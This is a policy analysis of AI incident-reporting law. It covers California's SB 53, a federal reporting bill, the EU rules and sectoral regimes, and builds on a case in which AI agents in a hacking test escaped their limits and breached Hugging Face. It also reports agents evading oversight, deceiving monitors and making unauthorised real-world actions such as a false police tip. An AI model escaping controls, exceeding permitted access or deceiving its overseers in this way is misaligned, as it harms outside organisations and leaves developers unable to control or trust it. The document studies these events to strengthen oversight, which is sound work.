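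The exclusion for evaluations probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit attacks on the software inside the test, not deception of OpenAI. The company could argue that rewarding agents for breaking through defences, with reduced safeguards, also encourages them to break through OpenAI's own defences. But that argument would extend the exclusion to almost any escape from almost any hacking test. The exclusion is even less likely to apply to the conduct in May, much of which took place during training.

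The clause also requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could point out that the agents were pursuing a test score and that the main model was an internal prototype. But OpenAI itself described the incident as a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The Act gives no baseline for "increased". The breach may have shown that the risk was already higher than people thought without raising it, and it is unclear whether that would count.

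The first three parts therefore give no clear basis for a report, and the fourth is open to argument. If the fourth did apply, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report after it "discovered" the incident. The deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack, if discovery came with the June alert; 20 July if it came on 5 July; and 4 August if it came on the day OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face. The public announcement on 21 July would not have met any of these deadlines by itself, because the law requires a report to the Office of Emergency Services.

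### The hearing of 10 August

Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, whether the office had received any reports through its portal. Snow replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold".

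Snow did not say which threshold he meant or mention the deception clause. Most of the evidence on that clause came out later, when the outside researchers published their findings about the logs on 26 August. His statement gives the state's position, but with much less reasoning than a ruling would.

The Assembly's briefing paper also gave lawmakers an incomplete account of SB 53. It says the law requires reports of incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but leaves out incidents involving deception. Loss of control counts if it injures even one person, but Bauer-Kahan said it counts only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. That error does not undermine her broader complaint that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state would learn about a serious cyberattack. She also said the companies' voluntary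 disclosures were probably more useful than anything SB 53 would produce. Snow said his office was reviewing the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change.

### Did the law work as intended?

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services later told Pho that SB 53 was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". The bill's history supports this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Officials cannot demand reports that the statute does not require. Governor Newsom's office says the law was designed to be updated as threats change.

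Still, "cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" is an odd description of the breach. Readers would usually take it to mean that criminals had attacked OpenAI, but here OpenAI's own models attacked Hugging Face. Snow himself told lawmakers at the hearing that the recent incidents differed from the usual cyber threats because there was no human attacker.

Senator Wiener and other critics argue that the threshold missed the kind of event an AI safety law should catch. SB 53's findings support their argument. In them, the Legislature named AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers of advanced AI, and said that reporting should help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. Both dangers were present in July. Findings don't create duties, but they are good evidence of the Legislature's concerns. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's original bill, told Pho that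 governments should plan for attacks before they happen, as they do in national security.

Wiener also believes that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the breach. That is plausible because SB 1047 did not require an incident to cause harm. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach raised the risk of a catastrophe.

The two sides are largely answering different questions. The Office of Emergency Services is describing the law the Legislature enacted, and it is right about the three parts that require harm. Wiener is saying that the Legislature should have enacted a different one, and the breach is good evidence for his view.

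### How much one breach can prove

Under a harm test, whether a developer must report an incident depends on who or what its agents happen to harm. If the same agents had searched a hospital's servers for answers and disrupted a patient's treatment, the loss-of-control clause could well have required a report, even though their capabilities and OpenAI's failures would have been the same. The choice of victim is therefore a poor basis for deciding which incidents must be reported to a government that wants warning of what models can do.

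The breach also shows how useful early information can be to other developers. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's witness told the August hearing that the company had done the review because of the OpenAI incident. Meta disclosed an incident too. SB 53 required none of these disclosures, but they don't show that voluntary reporting works well enough, because nobody knows how many incidents companies have kept to themselves. In September, Pho writes, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

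It is much harder to show that a lower threshold would have prevented the attack. If California had required notice within 72 hours of an agent taking control of a developer's internal systems, OpenAI's discovery on 5 July would have led to a notice by 8 July, the day agents got back onto the internet. But OpenAI's responders had far more evidence than a short notice would contain, and the company had restarted its tests the day before. Officials might have asked better questions after reading the notice, or they might have filed it without acting.

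The case also doesn't show how many reports a lower threshold would generate, or how many would be worth reading. Anthropic's three cases came from one company's review of one type of test. The Hugging Face breach shows that California's threshold excludes at least one serious event, but drafters need other evidence to decide how far to lower it.

### The amendment OpenAI asked for

In its own proposal on 21 August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. According to Constantin, OpenAI has in mind conduct that "could bypass" another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

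The word "could" is an improvement because it removes the need to wait for harm. The rest of the wording is narrow and closely follows the Hugging Face breach. An incident must meet both parts of the definition, so an agent that shut down a water company's pumps without exposing confidential information would fall outside it. It is doubtful whether the definition would cover the events that offered a chance of warning before the attack, those of 27 June and 5 July, when the agents had compromised only OpenAI's own systems. Constantin describes the proposal as a duty to monitor, so a drafter would have to make sure it also included a duty to notify the state.

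Extending SB 53 to training and evaluation would change less than it seems, because the law already covers unreleased models and requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use. The law may not cover a model that is partway through training and still below the computing threshold, since it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above that threshold. But the main reason California required no report in July was the requirement of death or injury, not this gap. That requirement would remain unless the Legislature also rewrote the definition of a critical safety incident.

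No amending bill appears to have followed by early December 2026. Lawmakers questioned AI executives again in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, Singer and colleagues wrote that California's remaining tasks include getting the government enough information about serious incidents.

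## Deciding which events must be notified

A drafter who wants a lower threshold than California's must make five choices: whether to list events or test their severity, whether near misses count, whether the duty covers unreleased models, how sure the developer must be, and how to count events that repeat. Each indented clause below is an invented example that takes one choice to an extreme.

### Listing events or testing severity

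A regime can invite reports of any possible problem, list the types of event that count, or set a threshold based on outcomes, system behaviour or breaches of procedure. Wei and Heim describe these options and think it is unclear which suits AI. Inviting reports of any possible problem works only if reporting is voluntary, since no agency could enforce a duty that broad. A mandatory regime therefore needs a list, a threshold or both.

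A pure severity test is short:

> A developer shall notify the agency of any event involving its model that causes serious harm to the public.

This clause covers events that nobody foresaw. It fails because the developer decides what "serious" means early, when it knows least. The EU's AI Act has the same weakness, since three of the four parts of its definition of a "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote, depend on the word "serious".

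A list asks for less judgement:

> A developer shall notify the agency when its model (a) enters a computer system without the owner's permission, (b) disables a monitoring tool, or (c) copies its own weights to a place the developer did not approve.

An engineer can apply such a list without a lawyer, but the list misses whatever its drafter did not think of. The Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police did none of these three things. Companies may also read a list's exemptions literally. Wei and Heim cite research on US state data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts in which the thieves also took the encryption key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

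A useful middle course is to choose triggers that indicate severity but that people at the scene can observe, as the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does for road crashes. Since 2021 it has required named companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise. Companies must report a crash sooner if an airbag inflated, the vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or someone died or went to hospital. For automated driving systems, a tow-away also counts. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that a broad, objective definition of a crash limits the need for companies to make subjective judgements.

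A drafter can do the same for AI by listing observable events that tend to accompany danger, then adding a narrow severity test for events the list doesn't anticipate. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, also uses a list. According to the LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill has four independent triggers, and three of them require no harm, unlike most of California's.

### Whether near misses count

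A regime that waits for harm would say:

> A developer shall notify the agency of an event only if it has caused death or injury.

This is close to California's rule for most events, which missed the Hugging Face breach. The opposite extreme is also easy to write:

> A developer shall notify the agency of any event that could have caused serious harm.

A clause that requires developers to report events that could have caused harm could cover almost anything a general-purpose model does. If an agent deletes a practice database, a cautious lawyer will note that it could have been a hospital's. The clause needs some measure of how close an event came to causing harm.

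The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, defines a near miss as an event in which harm was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk to national security or public safety, and was avoided "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. The bill's examples include a third party's conduct and luck. The distinction is sensible because officials have little to do when a safeguard stops an attack as intended, but when an attack fails only because its target was offline, they learn that the developer had no working defence.

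The word "only" is a weakness, and "mainly" would be safer. If a safeguard delayed the model for ten minutes and luck prevented the harm, the company could say that luck was not the only reason. The test also leaves out cases in which two safeguards failed and the third held, which most safety engineers would want to know about.

Mandatory near-miss reporting is largely untested in AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the older industries that Wei and Heim studied, near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary, and mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm. They also find a consensus that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

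In 2026, NHTSA declined to add near misses to its crash reports because doing so would increase the burden on companies. That was reasonable for cars, because an automated car may brake to avoid something many times a day and NHTSA already has thousands of real crashes to study. The case for including near misses is much stronger for frontier AI, which has had so few disasters that a regulator would have almost nothing to learn from without them.

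### Training, evaluation and internal use

The narrowest rule on which models count would be:

> This duty applies to models that the developer has made available to the public.

If developers had to notify the government only of incidents involving released models, anyone could check whether a model was covered. But this rule would have excluded the internal research model responsible for most of the Hugging Face breach. It would also exclude every model until its release. Anthropic used its Mythos Preview model, which has advanced capabilities relevant to cyberattacks, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues.

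The widest rule creates a different problem:

> This duty applies to the conduct of any model at any stage of development, including tests.

Without an exclusion like California's for evaluations, this clause would penalise careful testing. Moran's bill excludes behaviour that meets three conditions: it arose solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour is "not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment". The last condition is awkward, because developers run evaluations to find out what a model will do in deployment. A company that trusts its tests would therefore have to report most bad results, and to avoid reporting them it would have to argue that the tests don't predict behaviour in deployment.

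A simpler rule would exempt behaviour that a test is designed to provoke, provided that its effects stay inside the test environment. Developers would not have to report an agent that attacks a dummy server, but they would have to report the agents that reached Hugging Face and the model that filed real visa applications, because the effects went beyond the test environment. They would still have to report unexpected deception during training, because no test was designed to provoke it.

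### How sure the developer must be

A standard of certainty gives the developer control of the deadline:

> A developer shall notify the agency after determining that a reportable event has occurred.

A company that never finishes its analysis never has to notify anyone. A standard of suspicion avoids this at a price:

> A developer shall notify the agency whenever an employee or a monitoring tool has reason to suspect a reportable event.

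Automated monitors produce many alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that people have to sort the false ones from the real ones. This clause would require developers to report the false alerts to the government too.

NHTSA's threshold for reporting is close to suspicion. A company has "notice" of a crash when it receives information from any source, including a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. NHTSA wants reports while the evidence is fresh. The rule works because a crash is a distinct, easily recognised physical event. "The model may have misled its monitor" is a much vaguer allegation, and a duty to pass on every such claim would produce a lot of noise.

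The best standard for AI is probably reasonable belief, which New York and Illinois use. Moran's bill uses the wording "knows, or reasonably believes". A drafter still has to specify whose knowledge counts. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board in May 2026, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it. A clause could treat the company as knowing whatever its safety, security and operations staff know.

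Complaints from outside the company should also count. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. However, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers have trouble observing incidents involving models whose weights anyone can download, and argue that reporting should extend to others in the supply chain.

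### One notice or many

Sidhu and colleagues list the counting of repeated failures as an open problem. Here is one extreme:

> A developer shall submit a separate notice for each occurrence.

If each event required its own notice, Anthropic would have had to file 20 for its model's visa applications, and OpenAI thousands for the attack on Hugging Face. Counting events separately can also miss serious harm. If an agent takes $500 from each of 10,000 customers, the total is $5 million, but no single theft would reach a $1 million threshold.

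The other extreme is:

> Events with a common cause count as one incident.

OpenAI could then have sent one notice in May about agents escaping their limits and treated the July attack as part of the same incident.

Regulators elsewhere have tried several ways of reducing duplication. NHTSA used to receive reports of the same crash from several companies, such as the vehicle's operator and the developer of its software. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) found that the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. Now only one company has to report, unless another has materially different information. Companies include less serious crashes in monthly reports. According to its *MDR Data Files*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted summary reports about medical devices under a special programme from 1999 to April 2019.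 Summaries save time but omit details of individual events.

For AI, a developer could notify the agency of the first event immediately and report repeats monthly. It would send a new notice if a repeat involved a new victim, a different model or the failure of a control that had previously worked. Any threshold for financial losses or injuries should apply to the total across the first event and its repeats.

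### A wide net: the AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran introduced his bill in June 2026, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). It would require developers of designated models to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days, or sooner if there were an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It covers seven categories:

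- attempts by a model to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access;
- theft of model weights, attempts at theft with a credible prospect of success, and a model's own attempts to move weights out;
- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can, "when unprompted", materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for security or safety;
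- capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- near misses involving any of these;
- anything the Secretary adds by regulation.

The bill would probably have required OpenAI to file a report before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission, which fits the first category even though nobody had been harmed. If the Secretary had designated the model and the team's knowledge counted as the company's, the report would have been due in early June, more than a month before the attack. Designation by capability could include an unreleased prototype, which a list of named products would miss.

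The first category has no minimum severity. Suppose a coding agent cannot open a file, tries another tool and succeeds. It has arguably circumvented a safeguard, and agents may do this many times a day. Unless the Secretary's guidelines narrowed the category, a developer could have to submit thousands of reports about trivial events.

Three of the seven categories cover what a model can do, even if it has not done it, which could give the government early warning. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, published by the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says the government needs a "reliable window" into models that develop dangerous capabilities. But incident deadlines don't suit capabilities well, because a capability doesn't happen on a particular day and every new version of a model may have it. The research category has another flaw. Models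 usually do research when someone asks them to, so a developer could say that its model had shown nothing "unprompted", however much research it was doing.

Developers should report capabilities in a separate report, before they begin using a model internally and again when testing reveals a significant change. They can already brief agencies voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum describes briefings about a novel capability or early results from a developer's own testing, on terms that both sides agree to. These briefings may well be franker than a legal filing, but a company can stop giving them at any time.

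### The case for a low threshold

GovAI's September 2026 brief would require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It argues that although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public learned about recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, hacked companies and AI firms' own disclosures. In one of those incidents, agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

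This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all three states exempt mandatory reports from public records requests, so the public rarely sees them. The brief also says that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, so at least one government body was told through an official channel. California's statement that the breach fell below its threshold is better evidence. GovAI's other main argument, which doesn't depend on who learned of the incidents, is that the limited, voluntary investigations that followed some of them produced concrete safety lessons, and a developer cannot pass on the lessons of an incident it never discloses.

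### Volume

Reviewing reports under NHTSA's fairly low threshold would take fewer than four full-time posts, although the most common objection to a low threshold is that an agency will receive more reports than it can handle. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates, from about 110 companies, which will spend two hours on each report. It estimates that its own staff can review three-quarters of them in 15 minutes each and will need an average of two hours for each of the rest, a total of 6,582 hours a year.

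Until June 2025, companies had to report every crash involving an automated driving system. Now they must report a crash that caused just minor property damage only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something. The change mostly removed cases in which another driver bumped into an automated car. NHTSA had reviewed thousands of reports and concluded that minor bumps were less likely to provide useful information. This and other changes, along with better estimates, cut the expected burden on companies from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that the new order dropped some useful reporting and did little about companies that under-report.

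NHTSA knew which reports it could do without because it had collected them. That is a good argument for starting with a low reporting threshold and requiring a review after a year or two, since it is much harder to start with a high threshold and work out which reports are missing.

The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, covering suspected deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. There are far fewer frontier developers than device makers, but their agents act far more often than an infusion pump breaks, so neither regime is a reliable basis for forecasting the number of AI incident reports.

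An example with invented figures shows what matters. Suppose agency staff spend six hours on each notice, and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year. Reading 200 notices takes 1,200 hours, which is less than one post. Reading 5,000 takes 30,000 hours, or about 17 posts. (At NHTSA's average of 41 minutes, 5,000 would take about two posts, but a notice about a model's behaviour is likely to be harder to assess than a crash form.)

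Whether that time is well spent depends on the share of notices that matter:

| Share that matter | Out of 200 notices | Out of 5,000 notices | Staff hours for each one that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 500 | 60 |
| 1% | 2 | 50 | 600 |
| 0.1% | Probably none | 5 | 6,000 |

NHTSA values an hour of an analyst's time at $107.54. At that rate, even the bottom row works out to about $645,000 per important notice. That would be far too much to spend to learn about a dented bumper, but well worth it for early warning of an attack on a hospital network.

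Staff shortages are a bigger problem than cost. Suppose a high threshold produces 200 notices, of which 20 matter, and a low one produces 5,000, of which 50 matter. An agency with three staff has 5,400 hours, enough to read 900 notices in full. It can read all 200 notices under the high threshold and find the 20 that matter. If it reads 900 of the 5,000 at random, it will find about nine that matter, fewer than half as many.

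Screening reverses the result. If staff spend 15 minutes screening each of the 5,000 notices, they use 1,250 hours and have time left to read about 690 in full. If the screening picks out four-fifths of the notices that matter, the agency finds 40 of them. A low threshold therefore needs a short, standard form that staff can assess quickly. New York's barely staffed office could not manage 5,000 notices a year without such a form.

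An agency that can read every notice may still be unable to act on the important ones, because following up takes longer than reading. Federal auditors sampled 35 NHTSA investigations from 2018 to 2021 and found that 33 had missed their deadlines, according to Motor1's *Feds fault NHTSA on deadline failures*.

### Over-reporting, vague terms and secrets

Companies may also send notices only to protect themselves. Under Moran's bill, a violation could bring a fine of up to $2 million, and each day would count as a separate offence. A needless notice takes only a few hours of work, so a cautious lawyer will send everything. The agency can reduce needless notices by publishing examples of events it does not want reported and by reserving fines for unreasonable failures to report. The bill would partly address the problem by requiring the Secretary to consider a company's good faith when setting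 a fine.

Low thresholds can be clear, although critics also object that they are vague. Most engineers would know what "entered a computer system without the owner's permission" meant, whereas California's high threshold, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is very hard to apply. The objection does hold for some low thresholds, including the phrase "otherwise undermine" human control in Moran's first category.

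The objection about secrets is stronger. A notice about stolen weights or a new hacking capability could help an attacker who obtained it. Moran's bill exempts reports from public disclosure, but it also requires the Secretary to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about them and allows sharing with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak. The first notice should therefore leave out technical detail. If a model broke into a water company's network, for example, officials would need to know that it happened, but could learn how through a secure channel later.

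### Looking less closely

A developer can report only what it knows about, so a low reporting threshold may discourage it from looking for incidents. An odd log entry is much easier to overlook than a death. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law already gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome.

Companies in other industries sometimes report late or incompletely, even when the law is clear. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million medical device reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers met the 30-day deadline for 71% of the reports and missed it for nearly 14%, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. About 7% of death reports were late, compared with 14% of malfunction reports, which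 suggests that companies are slower to report when nobody has been hurt. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

These figures cover only events that manufacturers reported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of healthcare professionals and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event involving a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. Many events evidently go unreported, although the surveys varied widely and individual clinicians are in a different position from companies with a legal duty to report.

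Car companies have had similar problems. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, listed more than 120 crash reports that appeared to have arrived late, some by several months or more. NHTSA also asked about possibly unreported crashes that customers had described in complaints. The letter opened an inquiry and did not establish a violation. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, reported that the automated-taxi company Cruise paid $1.5 million for failing to report fully on an October 2023 crash involving a pedestrian. NHTSA's *Consent Order* records that Cruise reviewed its earlier reports and had to add details to four of them about how its automated system had performed.

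NHTSA can catch some of these failures because it also reads police reports, news stories and customer complaints. AI regulators have fewer independent sources. The victim of a hack may not know that an AI agent was responsible, let alone whose agent it was. This is one reason GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.

A drafter can reduce the incentive to avoid looking for incidents by requiring developers to monitor their models, as OpenAI has proposed for California, and by treating them as knowing whatever a reasonable monitoring system would have found. Legal protection for honest reports (a safe harbour) would also help. Under Moran's bill, the Secretary could demand records and testimony to check whether a developer had complied with the reporting duty, without first showing that an incident had taken place.

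## Setting the deadline, contents and protections of the first notice

In 2026, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It waited a month to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. According to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation ended.

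A low notification threshold makes this kind of delay more likely unless the first notice is easy to write. Suppose a developer has 100 reportable events a year, most of them minor. If each notice takes three hours, the developer spends 300 hours a year. If each needs a three-week investigation by one engineer, the total is about 12,000 hours, or roughly the work of seven full-time engineers. A developer facing that much work will look for reasons why an event isn't reportable.

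The notice must also be provisional, so that staff can send it before they know what happened, and correctable, so that an honest mistake doesn't become an offence. Otherwise the company's lawyers will hold it back until every sentence is legally safe.

### What the first notice should contain

Here is an invented notice that would be good enough:

> At 14:10 on 3 March, a monitoring tool alerted us that an unreleased model had logged in to a water company's billing server during a coding test. We stopped the test at 14:40 and told the water company at 16:00. We do not know how the model got in or whether it copied anything. We have frozen the logs. Our duty engineer will answer questions at any hour on the number below.

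An engineer could write this notice in ten minutes, and an official could use it to decide whether to call the water company, warn other utilities or do nothing. The table separates what officials need at this stage from what can wait.

| First notice | Later report |
|---|---|
| What staff saw, in a few plain sentences | The full chain of events |
| When the event began, when someone first noticed it and when the company came to believe it was reportable | Why detection took as long as it did |
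| Which model, and whether it is public | The model's instructions, outputs and settings |
| Whether the event is continuing, and what the company has done to stop it | The root cause and the permanent fix |
| Who outside the company may be affected, and whether they know | Measured losses and injuries |
| What the company does not yet know | Similar events and near misses |
| A contact who can answer questions at any hour | Any argument about which legal category applies |

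The rules should let a developer amend a notice freely and withdraw it if the event turns out to be harmless. The agency should keep withdrawn notices on file, because it may want to ask about several false alarms with the same cause. A developer should have to correct a notice promptly once it learns that something important in it is wrong. It should face fines over a notice's contents only for statements it knew were false or made without caring whether they were true.

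### When the clock should start

The clock should start at reasonable belief, as in New York and Illinois, and not at the event or its "discovery". That standard still leaves two gaps, the first of which is slow detection. Hoefer counts at least three clocks in the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, who complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. Most of that time passed before Anthropic noticed anything, so a 72-hour deadline from reasonable belief would barely have shortened the delay, and only better monitoring would have helped much. The notice should therefore give the dates of both the event and its detection, so that officials can see which companies are slow to notice what their models do.

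A company can also avoid forming a belief by leaving an alert half-investigated. A drafter can close this gap by requiring the company to send the notice, marked "unresolved", if a member of staff has looked at an alert and still cannot rule out a reportable event after seven days. Alerts that staff dismiss as false on the first day would never reach the government.

### The EU's definition of a serious incident

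The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Two reporting duties use this definition. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including frontier developers. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes the Article 55 duty, so frontier developers shouldn't rely on it for their reporting rules.

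Under Article 55, providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay. The duty covers more companies than the American state laws do. Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for laboratory staff, puts the threshold for models deployed in the EU at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

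### Deadlines of two, five, ten and fifteen days

"Without undue delay" is not a number. The numbers come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which sets the deadline for an initial report by the type of harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
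| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period runs from the day the company first knows, or thinks it reasonably likely, that its model was involved in causing the incident. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report no later than 60 days after that.

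Suppose an agent damages a power grid beyond repair, a patient dies as a result, and the developer first suspects on 6 March that its model was responsible. The initial report on the grid is due by 8 March, and the report on the death by 16 March. If the agent got in by hacking, a report on the breach is also due by 11 March. In practice, the developer would cover everything in one report on 8 March. Its first update would then be due by 5 April. If it resolved the incident on 1 June, its final report would be due by 31 July.

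Severity therefore does two jobs in the EU. It decides whether a company must report at all, and then how soon. But the order of the deadlines is not a ranking of how bad the harms are, since a death allows five times as long as a disrupted power grid. A better explanation is urgency. Officials can still limit the damage from a failing grid or a spreading cyberattack, while a death is already beyond remedy. (This reasoning fails if the same model is about to kill someone else, and the Code has no shorter deadline for that case.)

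Drafters should not copy the two-day deadline's restriction to "irreversible" disruptions, because a company may be unable to tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. The allowance for suspicion covers only the link between the model and the disruption, not how long the disruption will last. Officials also need to hear at once about disruptions that may be short-lived, such as a blackout that engineers might fix within days.

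The initial report also requires more than it should. The Code lists nine items of information, and seven are due at the start, including the chain of events and any recommendations for the authorities. Only the root-cause analysis and the patterns found in monitoring can wait. A company may answer "to the best of its knowledge" and record what it doesn't yet have, which makes the two-day deadline feasible. The last of the nine items can include data on near misses, but only those connected to a serious incident, so a company doesn't have to report a near miss on its own.

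### How binding the EU rules are

The reporting duty in Article 55 is law, but the Code is optional, and a company can show that it complies in some other way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Kodama and Chen, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had signed the safety chapter by January 2026, while Meta had declined.

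The law firm Latham & Watkins criticises the Code for leaving open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. The Hugging Face breach shows the complaint is justified. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta point out that OpenAI may have had no duty to report, because the breach arguably caused none of the four harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Code does list cyberattacks, and Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither can widen that definition.

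OpenAI could also argue that the duty covered GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack but not the unreleased research model's, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Code, however, refers to the entire life of a model. If the five-day deadline applied and ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, the report was due by 25 July.

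### Staged reports in cybersecurity and finance

Regulators of banks and power companies have already solved much of the timing problem by asking for several short reports instead of one long one.

The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. In it, the company only has to state whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The company must then send a notification with a first assessment of severity within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a final report within a month of that notification. The authority must respond to the early warning, within 24 hours where possible, and offer advice if the company asks. An AI law should include the same duty to respond, because companies will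 write better notices if they can see that someone reads them.

DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, sets a shorter deadline. A bank must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The 24-hour limit is not strict, because a bank that classifies the incident as major after that point still has four hours from then. DORA's reporting rules also let a bank reclassify an incident as minor after reporting it, and a regime with a low reporting threshold needs a similar way to correct reports.

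The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, calls for companies to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Companies do not have to file these reports until a final rule from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it. Tech Jack Solutions, a cybersecurity website, describes both time limits as proposed.

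| | First report | Next | Final report | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | At least every four weeks while unresolved | 60 days after resolution | Optional way to meet a binding duty |
| NIS2 | 24 hours from awareness | 72 hours from awareness | One month after the 72-hour notification | Binding through national laws, which were due in October 2024 and which many countries passed late |
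| DORA | 4 hours from classification, normally within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the latest interim report | Binding since January 2025 |
| CIRCIA | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours from a ransom payment | Promptly, when important new facts emerge | No fixed date; updates end when the company reports that the incident is over | Not binding until a final rule takes effect |

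These laws would not fill the gap for AI, because they generally put the duty on the company whose systems suffered the incident, which in the July attack was Hugging Face. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a computer system or its data. An AI law has to put the duty on the AI system's developer, which may be the only party that knows an AI agent was involved.

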